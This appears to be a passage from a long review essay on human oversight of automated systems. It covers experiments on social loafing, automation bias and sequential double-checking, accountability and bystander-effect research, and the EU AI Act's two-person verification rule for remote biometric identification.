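Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues ran a companion experiment with professional pilots in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center and published it in 2001 as *Aircrews and Automation Bias*. The crews made these errors too, so inexperience cannot fully explain the students' results.

However, Skitka notes that the Ames experiment tested only two-person crews, not pilots flying alone. It therefore shows that two trained people can still make these errors, but not how many more one of them would have made. Lone pilots might have missed twice as many events, in which case the second pilot was very valuable, or the same number, in which case the second pilot added nothing. Comparing the crews with pilots who flew alone in earlier experiments would help only if the tasks, displays and failures were closely matched.

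Later researchers have sometimes overlooked that only the student experiment had a solo group, which is needed to compare teams with individuals. For example, *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) cites both the pilot and student experiments as finding no obvious benefit of teams over individuals.

### Counting the checks in a simulated chemical plant

Researchers in Berlin built a task that records every check. The participant plays an operator in the control room of a chemical plant and has three jobs to do at once. The first is ordering the right amounts of chemicals, which takes mental arithmetic. The second is opening and closing valves in sequence to change the coolant. The third is watching an automated system that diagnoses one reaction chamber after another and proposes an action, such as reducing the temperature. To verify a diagnosis, the operator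 has to click on two readings and compare them with it. If the operator does nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappears and another soon follows.

Domeinski and others (2007) and Manzey and others (2013) compared people who believed they were watching the automation alone with people who believed a crewmate was watching it too. According to Cymek and colleagues' summary, those who believed they had a crewmate made significantly fewer checks and ran a higher risk of omission errors. This is social loafing in the strict sense, because the researchers measured effort and found it was lower. But neither team compared the combined work of two people with that of one. The lone operators had performed so close to the maximum that a pair had little room to do better (a ceiling effect).

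In their own experiment, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey randomly assigned 36 people, nearly all of them students, to work alone or in pairs. Partners met beforehand and sat next to each other, but a partition separated them and they were not allowed to talk. The experimenters told them that only the team's performance would count and that neither would see what the other had found. Each partner actually worked on a separate copy of the task, and the researchers combined their records afterwards. The automation made 144 diagnoses over about 48 minutes, all of them correct, so the experiment measured how people checked the diagnoses, not whether they detected failures.

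People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, or 78 percent. People in pairs each checked about 85, or 59 percent. Adding one partner thus lowered each person's checking rate by 19 percentage points, somewhat more than the 15 points Sagan assumed for each additional guard. In relative terms, each person made about a quarter fewer checks, compared with the 15 percent reduction Bunn assumed. This result can't settle the disagreement between Sagan and Bunn, because they differed over what happens as the group keeps growing, and the experiment tested no group larger than two.

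On average, at least one member of the pair checked 125 of the diagnoses, or 87 percent. This is 13 more than a lone operator checked, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to the paper's abstract, social loafing can "fully compensate" the gain in reliability expected from a second person. The averages suggest that it offset only about half of the gain. If each member had checked as many diagnoses as a lone operator, and they had chosen them independently, the pair would have covered about 137, a gain of 25 rather than 13.

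This estimate is very uncertain. The published test result is compatible with pairs checking anywhere from about 6 fewer diagnoses than a lone operator to about 31 more, which would mean checking practically all of them. The test also appears to count each pair's joint score twice, once for each member, which would make the real uncertainty even greater. This result cannot show that two people are no better than one, but it does make it unlikely that the pairs were much worse.

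Pairs clearly outperformed lone operators in the first two of the session's twelve blocks. Most of this advantage then disappeared, because lone operators checked slightly more as they got used to the work, while people in pairs checked slightly less. In a longer experiment, closer to the hours-long watches on a ship, the advantage might have disappeared entirely, or the decline might have levelled off.

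People in pairs agreed much less than lone operators that they were solely responsible for the monitoring. Yet the two groups reported similar motivation and sense of liability, and rated their own performance about equally. As with Darley and Latané's bystanders, the record of people's behaviour showed a difference that asking them how committed they felt would have missed.

People in pairs may have spent the time they saved on their other two jobs, managing the chemicals and the coolant, for which each was solely responsible. That would have been sensible if a colleague was also watching the automation. The researchers recorded performance on those jobs but did not report it, so readers cannot tell whether people did less work overall or moved their effort to where it was needed.

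The ban on talking also prevented partners from dividing the work. If they had agreed to take alternate chambers, they could have covered all 144 diagnoses by checking 72 each, fewer than the 85 they did check. Having both partners check the same diagnosis would have added little, since anyone who opened both readings had the information needed to judge it.

### When people expect to see their own results

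In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek followed this up with two experiments in which the automation sometimes failed. People who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's performance to be evaluated made significantly fewer checks than people working alone, and each found 25 percent fewer failures. Even the partners' combined results were no better than those of one person working alone.

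Whether loafing on this scale cancels the benefit of a partner depends on how many failures a lone operator finds. If one person finds 70 percent, two who each find a quarter fewer, and whose misses are independent, still find 77 percent. The pair loses its advantage only if the lone operator finds more than about 89 percent, or if the partners tend to miss the same failures. Checking in the simulated plant is tedious but not difficult, so a diligent person can do nearly all of it and a partner adds little. The same amount of loafing would leave more of the benefit in tasks where even a careful person often misses things, such as reading X-rays.

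Other participants in these experiments also shared the monitoring, but expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards. They checked the automation and found failures about as well as people working alone, and these pairs did have an advantage. The feedback was due only after the experiment, so it could not have taught anyone to do the task better. Expecting it, which is a mild form of accountability, changed people's behaviour.

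In the experiment, people who expected individual feedback found more failures as well as making more checks, so at least some of the additional checking was genuine. If they had only made more checks, they might have been clicking through the readings to improve their record, much as Bainbridge's operators copied down numbers without noticing what they were. An employer who starts logging who opened which reading could encourage that kind of clicking. But the participants worked for one session in a laboratory, and it is unclear whether the effect would last through months of shifts in which the automation almost never fails and the feedback is always the same.

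The plant experiments support each other, but they are not independent replications, because closely connected researchers ran them using similar simulations. In these simulations, people had several jobs to do at once and could not see their partner's work. In October 2024, Cymek still described experimental research on loafing among people who duplicate each other's checks as very scarce. The finding that individuals reduce their effort is better established, because it appeared in several experiments. It is much less certain whether this reduction cancels the benefit of a second person, and the answer probably depends on the task.

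### When the partner is weak

People sometimes work harder to make up for a weak partner, which psychologists call social compensation. Domeinski and others used the term in the title of their 2007 paper on monitoring automation.

In 1993, Karau and Williams proposed that people put effort into a shared task only as far as they expect it to help produce a result they value. This theory can account for both compensation and loafing. If your partner catches 95 out of 100 failures, your own checking can affect only the other 5, but if your partner catches 40, it can affect 60. The theory also fits the results on feedback. When only the team's result counts, you gain nothing by repeating your partner's check, but when you expect to see your own result, repeated checks count towards it too.

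Relying on compensation when designing oversight would be a mistake, because it depends on people knowing that their partner is weak. In the plant simulation, participants could not see each other's checks. On a real watch, a colleague who is looking at the screen may not be taking anything in. The clearest sign of a poor monitor is a missed failure, but reliable automation may run for months without failing. During that time, a partner who checks nothing has the same record as one who checks everything, so the record gives a colleague no reason to work harder. Someone who checks an item after a colleague, and can see what the colleague found, has a better chance of discovering how good the colleague is.

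## Experiments with one person checking after another

In 2024, Cymek tested sequential checking, both blinded and unblinded, in two experiments that used the same task. Participants searched 320 images of visual noise, textured like mammograms, for the letter E, with the letter F as a decoy. A tenth of the images contained one or two Es, for a total of 36. Each image stayed blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of the image they uncovered and how long they took. They could search as long as they liked, but a coloured frame warned them when they went over about nine seconds per image.

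### When neither inspector sees the other's marks

In the blinded experiment, 20 people worked alone, 19 believed they were the first inspector in a team of two, and 21 believed they were the second. To make the teams convincing, Cymek had partners log in together, showed a flashing icon as if folders were passing between their computers, and made second inspectors wait about eight minutes for the first folder. The computers were not connected. Participants were working for a team result, which Cymek produced afterwards by combining partners' records and counting a target as found if either partner had marked it.

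Nobody appears to have reduced their effort, since all three groups uncovered 87 to 90 percent of the image area and spent similar amounts of time on it. A person working alone found 39.8 percent of the targets on average, while a team found 70.9 percent. Cymek puts the expected score for two people working independently at 64.9 percent, although applying the independence formula to the published solo average gives 63.7 percent.

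The teams beat this prediction because their members scored better individually. First inspectors found 49.7 percent of the targets by themselves and second inspectors found 45.6 percent. If one person's misses were unrelated to the other's, two people with those scores would together find about 72.6 percent, slightly more than the teams did. A small shortfall would be expected if some targets are hard for everyone. The higher individual scores could easily be due to chance, since an experiment with groups of about 20 can reliably detect only large differences. For the same reason, the experiment is better evidence against severe loafing than against mild loafing.

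Teams spent nearly twice as long on each image. They found about 11 more targets than a person working alone, but also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.00 in 320 images compared with 1.60. The trade-off would be less favourable where targets are rarer. If only 4 images in 1,000 contained a target and people kept the same rates, each additional target found would come with three or four additional false alarms.

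### When the second inspector sees the first one's marks

The unblinded experiment had 19 new participants in each group. First inspectors knew their marks would go to a colleague. Second inspectors saw red squares that they believed were a colleague's marks, but a script generated them. For the first three quarters of the session, the script marked all 27 targets and nothing else. In the last quarter it marked nothing, which left nine targets for the second inspector to find unaided.

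Cymek scripted the first inspector's performance to make loafing by the second as likely as possible. A real first inspector would have found only about 45 percent of the targets, and a second who kept finding the rest would have had good reason to stay alert. The script gave every participant the same excellent partner, who then lapsed at the same point for everyone, as a reliable colleague might when tired or distracted.

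| Unblinded experiment | Working alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Team, combined afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Targets found in the last quarter | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| False alarms in 320 images | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

Second inspectors spent about a fifth less time on each image than first inspectors. Most of that gap arose because first inspectors took longer than people working alone, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. First inspectors may have taken longer because they expected a colleague to see their work. Second inspectors did not differ significantly from people working alone in time, area uncovered or targets found, so the experiment did not show social loafing in the strict sense of people making less effort in a group than alone.

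Second inspectors made far fewer false alarms than either of the other groups. They may have wanted stronger evidence before adding a mark to a colleague's work. But they found nearly as many targets as people working alone, so another possibility is that 27 correct examples had taught them what a target looked like. The script never marked anything wrongly, so the experiment could not show whether second inspectors would correct a colleague's false alarm, which is one of the main reasons to show them the first result.

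Second inspectors agreed less strongly than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.2 compared with 6.1 on a seven-point scale), though the difference fell just short of significance. Cymek takes it as a sign that people adjusted their effort deliberately, perhaps because they saw the second inspection as a quick check. If so, managers might be able to change this by explaining what the second check is for.

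The combined score of 67 percent needs more caution than the blinded teams' figure because it describes a team that could not have existed. In the last quarter of the session, real first inspectors marked four of the nine targets on average, but second inspectors saw none of those marks. The score therefore combines two searches that were effectively blinded for those images. A second inspector who had seen four genuine marks might have searched the other images either more or less carefully. Blinded teams found 70 percent of the targets in the same part of their session, so Cymek found no clear winner between the two methods and recommends repeating the unblinded experiment with real marks.

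In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) gave 198 participants 32 minutes to identify misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked collaboratively in pairs. This favours keeping the two judgements separate, although checking together involves more than seeing a colleague's marks.

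### Reliable partners and competing work

In two experiments that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022, participants did three jobs at once in a simulated chemical plant, one of which was checking product quality. When partners could not see each other's results, neither reduced their effort. Second checkers who could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked substantially fewer products and missed more defects than people working alone. They did not put the effort they saved into the job for which they alone were responsible. Even so, teams in both experiments checked more products and found more defects than one person did.

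Cymek suggests that workload explains why second checkers slackened so much more in the chemical plant than in the image search, because someone doing three jobs has more to gain from trusting a colleague. Other researchers have found that people hand more of a task to an algorithm when they are busy and overlook more of a machine's errors when they have several tasks. But research on loafing suggests that people loaf less on difficult work because they think their contribution is needed, in which case a heavy workload would make checkers loaf less.

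Conte and Jacobs (1997) suggests that workload is not the whole explanation, because a reliable first checker seems able to cause loafing even when the second has no other work. People in the experiment had only to check a document for errors. Second checkers spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had gone first, but not when the first person was less reliable. Cymek's experiments and the chemical-plant experiments also differed in what the second person saw. In Cymek's, a mark on an image showed exactly where the suspected target was. In the chemical-plant experiments, an alert about a chemical showed only that something was wrong, so verifying it meant checking every reading. A proper test of the workload explanation would have people do the same task with and without other jobs.

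A colleague's reputation seems to matter less to a second inspector than the colleague's visible work. In a simulated inspection of copper components, described in Bertović's 2016 book on materials testing, some second inspectors heard that the first was highly experienced. The first inspector's marks covered only 66 percent of the flaws. Second inspectors who had heard about this experience found as many flaws as those who had not, presumably because they could see how much the first inspector had missed.

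### Rare errors and planted ones

Targets in Cymek's images were also rare enough to cause the low-prevalence effect, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an early demonstration by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. Participants missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

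When targets are rare, people don't seem to become worse at telling them from harmless items. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found no consistent change in this ability across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Searchers did demand more evidence before reporting a target, which amounts to a higher threshold for intervening. The shift was larger when people learned after each item whether they had been right, probably because the feedback was nearly always that there was nothing to find. The largest shifts came from small studies, so the average may be exaggerated. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

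This helps explain why feedback can either strengthen or weaken oversight. In the plant-monitoring experiments, people who expected to see their own results at the end checked more. But a reviewer who is told "correct, no error" hundreds of times a day may come to expect that answer.

Faults are also rare for a second reviewer, and they can be even rarer in an unblinded check, where the second reviewer sees what the first has marked. If 1 item in 100 is faulty and the first reviewer marks nine tenths of the faults, the second will meet an unmarked fault only once in 1,000 items, and less often if the first reviewer catches more. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments disagree about whether having two people search reduces the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are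 rare. A pair can show this effect and still do better than one person at every level of prevalence.

One remedy is to plant known errors among the real items, as airports do with fake threat images. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), the only one that raised the detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. It also produced more false alarms.

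Becker and colleagues scattered the planted targets through the session instead. Students searched for a T among Ls, and a T was present in 10 percent of the real displays. The researchers added 50 displays that always contained a T and revealed it after each response. This helped students find more of the Ts in the real displays without a measurable rise in false alarms. In a later version with two possible targets, detection rose from 68.0 to 75.6 percent. Eye tracking showed that participants looked sooner at shapes resembling the target planted most often, but didn't look at more items before giving up.

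When participants were looking for either a T or an O and every planted target was the same letter, they became better at finding that letter but not the other. A final experiment indicated that planting works by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. An organisation that plants errors to keep its reviewers alert would have to make the planted errors resemble real ones, which is difficult if nobody has seen the errors it most fears.

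Planted errors also let supervisors measure how well each reviewer performs when real errors are too rare to show it. Airports can track each screener's score on the fake threats, and US screeners whose monthly score falls too low must retrain. It is less clear that planting errors is a better use of time than adding a second reviewer. In a 2016 study, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, screening with known targets inserted was no more sensitive than double screening.

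### When a robot checks first

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first inspector with an industrial robot arm called Panda. Students spent about 90 minutes looking for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Twenty-two worked alone while the robot supposedly inspected other boards. Another 20 received boards that the robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The arm moved over real boards in front of them but analysed nothing, as the researchers had prepared all the marks in advance. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session but left out five of the 24 defects in the last quarter.

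As in the mammogram task, participants uncovered each image by moving a window with the mouse, which the researchers used in place of eye tracking. By this measure, the two groups worked equally hard. Both uncovered around 90 percent of each board, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. They also rated their effort and sense of responsibility similarly. Yet those working after the robot found an average of only 3.3 of the five critical defects, compared with 4.2 for those working alone.

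Cymek and colleagues describe this as looking but not seeing. Participants kept moving the window across the board but paid less attention to what it revealed. Other researchers have reported that people using automated aids similarly opened the information they needed to spot an error but could not say afterwards what that information was. An employer who logged only how long each reviewer spent, or how much of a document they opened, would have seen no difference between the two groups.

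The difference in detection is less certain than the averages make it seem, because it rests on five defects and 42 students and is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference solely in the predicted direction. Its cause is also unclear. By the last quarter, students working after the robot had seen 240 images in which it had marked every defect, while those working alone had been finding defects throughout. The low-prevalence effect could therefore produce the same result without a loss of motivation. The misses also fit the definition of omission errors, since an automated aid had failed to flag the defects. No group worked after a human with the same record, so the experiment cannot show that people trust a robot more than a colleague.

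In the mammogram experiment, after their partner lapsed, second inspectors did about as well as people working alone. The partner's marks stopped altogether, which could have warned the inspectors that something had changed, and they uncovered slightly more of the images in that part of the session. The robot's lapse was much harder to notice because it missed a few defects but kept marking most of them correctly. This kind of partial failure is probably more realistic for a machine that usually works.

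The human check was still worthwhile. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, or about 95 percent, whereas people working alone found about 80 percent. The students caught two thirds of the defects the robot missed, which brought the combined total to about 98 percent if they left its correct marks in place. If they had searched as attentively as people working alone, the total would have been about 99 percent, and about half as many defects would have got through.

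The researchers chose a physical robot because people tend to treat robots as social partners, and they left open whether software would have the same effect. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues extend the idea to people who follow an AI system's recommendations without analysing them, but the article is a review with no new measurements. Onnasch told Robohub, in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, that people tend to lose much more motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback. Cymek said that researchers would need to test skilled workers in real workplaces to find out how big the problem is.

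### Why checking in turn looks better than watching together

Pairs outperformed individuals in both mammogram experiments and both chemical-quality experiments. When partners monitored simultaneously in other experiments, they often checked less and gained little or nothing as a pair. Task difficulty explains part of this difference. People searching the simulated mammograms missed more than half the targets, so a partner could catch far more than in the plant-monitoring experiments, where a lone operator was sometimes close to perfect.

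Participants could also skip a check more easily in the monitoring task, where each diagnosis soon disappeared and they always had other work to do. The mammogram images stayed on the screen until the inspector moved on, and inspectors had no other task.

Fear of being judged cannot explain why the blinded inspectors kept working, because they believed, like the monitoring partners who loafed, that only their team's result would be evaluated. Workload cannot be the whole explanation either, because the quality checkers in the 2022 experiments also had three jobs, and their teams still did better than individuals. Those experiments are the closest match to the monitoring studies, and they suggest that checking one after another has some advantage of its own. But none of these researchers tested both arrangements on the same task, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

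In all the image experiments, an inspector only had to click on a target for it to count as caught. Inspectors didn't have to point out what a colleague had missed, or hold up a shipment while the two argued about it.

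## Who feels responsible, and what the law requires

An inspector who finds a fault must also feel responsible for acting on it. To test whether extra people weaken that feeling, researchers have to measure it separately from effort.

"Responsibility" has several meanings. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, treats a responsibility as an obligation and accountability as being prepared to explain what one did. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* distinguishes the responsibility that courts enforce through punishment from a sense of responsibility, which involves thinking ahead about how one's actions could affect others. A lookout with a clear duty may face prosecution even if they feel little responsibility.

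### Making one overseer answerable

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people rely less on an automated aid when they expect to answer for their work. Students flew simulated flights on a computer, much as in the co-pilot experiment. The researchers made some of them feel accountable for speed, accuracy or overall performance. In *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (2012), Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu report that accountability for accuracy or overall performance reduced both omission and commission errors. They list no such benefit from accountability for speed.

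Students who made fewer errors had verified the aid's information more often. Response times did not differ between the groups, so the extra checks seem to have taken little time. The drop in omission errors contrasts with the co-pilot experiment, where neither a second crew member nor any of the instructions measurably reduced such errors.

Professional pilots responded differently. In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots that they would evaluate their use of the automation and interview them about it afterwards. For the others, they switched off the observation monitors, turned the video camera away and said the data-collection computer had broken down. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance. But pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they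 made fewer errors.

One explanation is that pilots already feel accountable for their flying, so the promise of an interview added little. The link between feeling accountable and checking is harder to interpret. The researchers found it only after the planned comparison had failed, and the pilots answered the questionnaire after flying, so careful checking may have led some to describe themselves as accountable. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu conclude that accountability works for professionals when they have internalised it, and advise airlines to build a culture that supports it. That may be good advice, but the researchers did not instil this internal sense of accountability and then observe its effect.

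The pilots also tended to remember seeing readings they had expected but that were not there. An overseer who sincerely reports having checked the gauges may therefore be wrong, which is a problem for organisations that rely on interviews to find out who checked what.

Wilkins tested the effect of accountability without an authority figure in the room. Forty people played a simulation in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: the number of resources shared, the player's score, and the automated partner's score. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was the study's direct measure of accountability. This is weak evidence because the study had so many measures and so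 few participants.

Wilkins also cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know who the audience will be. Workplaces rarely meet the second condition, since most employees know whom they must satisfy. The experiments were also short, and Wilkins notes that nobody knew how long the effects lasted.

The researchers did not vary whether participants had a human partner, so these studies do not measure dilution of responsibility. They also cannot separate responsibility from effort, because the accountable students checked more.

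### Feeling less responsible in company

Skitka came closer to separating effort from responsibility in the NASA experiment that compared students with and without an automated aid. Skitka asked students in both groups about their effort, and separately asked those with the aid whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Students with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events but rated their effort and the difficulty of the task about the same as students without it. A person can therefore leave some of the monitoring to a partner without feeling that they are trying less hard, although the partner here was a machine.

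In *Beyond self-serving bias* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2017), participants took actions that led to larger or smaller losses, sometimes alone and sometimes alongside someone else who could have acted. They felt less agency, the sense of having caused the outcome themselves, when someone else could have acted, even though it was always obvious who had caused it. Brain recordings also showed a weaker response to the outcome, which the researchers interpreted as reduced monitoring of results.

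That is the clearest evidence that the presence of others can affect how responsible people feel, apart from how much effort they make, because it compares actions participants had already taken. It suggests that an overseer who shares a watch might also learn less from the consequences of intervening or failing to intervene. But the outcomes were trivial compared with a collision, and feeling less agency after acting is different from failing to act.

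### How large is the bystander effect?

Research on emergencies directly measures how often people fail to act. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined studies from the 1960s to 2010, with 105 effect sizes and more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. By a common statistical conversion, if 70 percent of people would help when alone, about 55 percent would help with others present. By the same conversion, the effect in Darley and Latané's seizure experiment was about twice that average with one other listener and four times that average with four others. Designers who expect reviewers to behave like the students in that experiment are therefore assuming an unusually strong effect.

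An average effect of this size does not necessarily make a pair less likely to act than one person. If two people each have a 55 percent chance of acting and decide independently, the chance that at least one will act is 80 percent, compared with 70 percent for a person alone. Philpot (2020) notes more generally that a lower chance of each individual intervening does not establish how likely it is that anyone will. But independence is doubtful here too, because each person may take the other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

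Fischer and colleagues found that the effect was smaller in several conditions:

- people saw the situation as dangerous;
- a perpetrator was present;
- intervening carried a physical cost, such as the risk of injury;
- the other bystanders were real participants, whereas in some studies they were actors told to stay passive or people present only virtually;
- the bystanders knew each other, or were all men.

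They attribute the effect of danger to people recognising a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, which reduces the doubt that stops bystanders from acting. *The unresponsive bystander* (Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2006), an earlier experiment designed to test this idea, found the bystander effect when the danger was low but not when it was high. For some of the other conditions, they suggest that bystanders offer physical support, so a person who steps in expects help.

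Physical support matters little when the task is pressing a stop button, but the other conditions are relevant to oversight. Two officers who know each other and can both see rocks ahead are in a better position than two reviewers who have never met and know each other only as names on an approval screen. Many errors by automated systems also look harmless at first, such as a small drift from a planned track or one wrong line in a configuration file. People who object usually risk embarrassment or delay, and the effect was larger when the risks were not physical.

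The meta-analysis compares dangerous and harmless settings across studies that also differ in other ways, so danger may not explain all of the difference between them. The bystander effect should also be weaker among overseers, whose job requires them to act, than among people who happen upon an emergency, though the meta-analysis does not measure by how much.

### A drone with one option

An organisation can also reduce responsibility without adding anyone, by giving the overseer fewer choices. Cummings warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision aids could erode accountability if they weaken users' sense of moral agency. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Don't blame me*, with 274 participants who supervised a simulated delivery drone.

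Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of flights. In each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather, and ten seconds later six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, which left six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

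Participants with one option felt significantly less responsible than those with two, four or six, and less able to foresee or prevent the crash. Ratings did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six options, so people still felt responsible with far fewer options as long as they had some choice. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that judgments of the AI system's responsibility did not change between groups, but their own results show a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ.

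The group that felt least responsible also had the best results, because the system had removed every wrong action. Adding a second or third option reduced accuracy, and participants did no better with two options than with six. A weaker sense of responsibility may do no harm if the only aim is to prevent crashes and the system is nearly always right, but it matters when the system is wrong and the person is supposed to notice. Participants rejected all the options in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, and even those with a single option did so only about 3 percent of the time.

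Faas and colleagues call rejection a pseudo-choice because it could not rescue the drone. Many reviewers, unlike the drone supervisor, can prevent harm by refusing. For example, a reviewer who can only approve or refuse a software change can keep the existing version running by refusing it. Whether a reviewer with only these two options has real control therefore depends on what happens after a refusal.

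No available option could have saved the drone on the tenth flight, but participants with several options felt more responsible than those with only one. Giving overseers more options may therefore make them feel more responsible without giving them more control over the outcome. The result is limited because the participants were online volunteers with no real drone at stake, and because "responsible for the crash" can mean either having caused it or deserving blame for it. The experiment also had only one overseer at a time, so it shows how a machine can weaken the sense of responsibility, but not whether a human colleague would do the same.

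### Two people must confirm a match

Legislators usually want someone to be responsible before harm occurs as well as after. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and its fifth paragraph, unusually for a law, sets a minimum number of overseers. That paragraph applies to remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. It does not cover a passport gate that only confirms that a traveller is who she claims to be.

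Under Article 14(5), the organisation using the system may not act or make any decision based on a match unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

The rule guards against false matches. A system that scans 100,000 passers-by and wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false matches, even if nobody on its list has walked past. Each could lead to police stopping an innocent person. The rule doesn't help when the system fails to recognise someone on its list, because there is no match to review.

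The word "separately" requires two acts of verification. Without it, two officers could look at the screen together and agree, or one could sign for a check that only the other had made. "Confirmed" goes further than "verified", since a person who has compared the faces and remains unsure has not confirmed the match. Either verifier can therefore block the action alone. "Authority" matters because a junior employee who cannot refuse a match is a weak safeguard.

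The text requires the checks to be done "separately", but it does not explicitly forbid the second person from seeing the first one's answer. Under an explanatory recital, the two people may come from the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic records of their separate checks may be enough. An organisation could plausibly comply by having one officer confirm a match and pass it, marked as confirmed, to a colleague for the second check.

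How much this matters depends on how closely the two judgements are linked. Suppose each verifier, working alone, would wrongly confirm 10 percent of false matches. Two independent verifiers would let through 1 in 100. With high dependence, as Swain and Guttmann define it, they would let through between 5 and 6 in 100. Even with a blinded second check, both people start from the same image and the same machine suggestion, so their judgements are still linked. Asking each to pick the person out from several similar faces, without knowing which one the system chose, would reduce this dependence.

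The Act does give each verifier a reason to take care, because it requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each result. The accountability experiments suggest that this could help if the organisation uses the logs to check accuracy. If supervisors use them mainly to count how many matches each officer clears in an hour, they make officers accountable for speed.

A broad exception removes the two-person requirement for systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are among the fields where a false match can do the most damage. The exception has to come from legislation, so a police force cannot exempt itself. Where it applies, the general oversight duties in Article 14 remain.

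The rule also does not apply to anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

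### Blame without control

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that most rest on the untested assumption that people can do the overseeing. Sterz and colleagues summarise the evidence behind this criticism. People often accept wrong outputs, but they also override correct ones when they trust the system too little or themselves too much. Training and displays of the system's confidence have had inconsistent benefits. Green also objects that including a human can make a poor system look acceptable. He wants institutions to show that oversight works before they rely on it, rather than treat a person's presence as proof.

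In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, an operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had limited control over what happened.

Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies this idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The automated system failed to classify her correctly while the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber reached a settlement with the family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin treats the streaming as an example of how passive monitoring weakens attention. That is a reason for companies to expect such lapses, but it does not fully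 excuse the driver, because choosing to watch a show is different from missing a rare signal after half an hour of looking for it.

Htin's example of social workers who use child welfare risk scores is a purer case of blame without control. Others blame them for ignoring the data if they override the score and a child comes to harm, or for following the score if it turns out to be biased. A second social worker who countersigns the decision has no more power over the score than the first, but the agency can then point out that two trained people approved the decision.

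Some of Htin's remedies would change the overseer's job. A judge might have to enter reasons before seeing a risk score, and the system would prompt the judge to reconcile the two if they diverged. This amounts to a blinded check between person and machine. Other remedies would shift the burden of proof. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume its developer negligent unless the developer could show it had followed a recognised risk management standard.

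One argument for requiring human oversight is that it has sometimes worked. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught a system's errors, and research on designs that help people and systems work together. In one design, the system proposes a set of answers likely to contain the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This improved accuracy on certain tasks. People may also handle unusual cases better than a system and consider ethical issues that it ignores.

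Sterz and colleagues also address the problem of scapegoats. They argue that someone with real power over the outcome, enough knowledge and self-control meets the conditions for moral responsibility, and is an effective overseer if they also have the right intentions. An organisation that puts someone in charge without these conditions gets neither effective oversight nor someone it can fairly blame. On this view, a law that requires a human overseer should also require these conditions. Article 14 partly does this by calling for overseers who can understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, and by warning specifically about automation bias.

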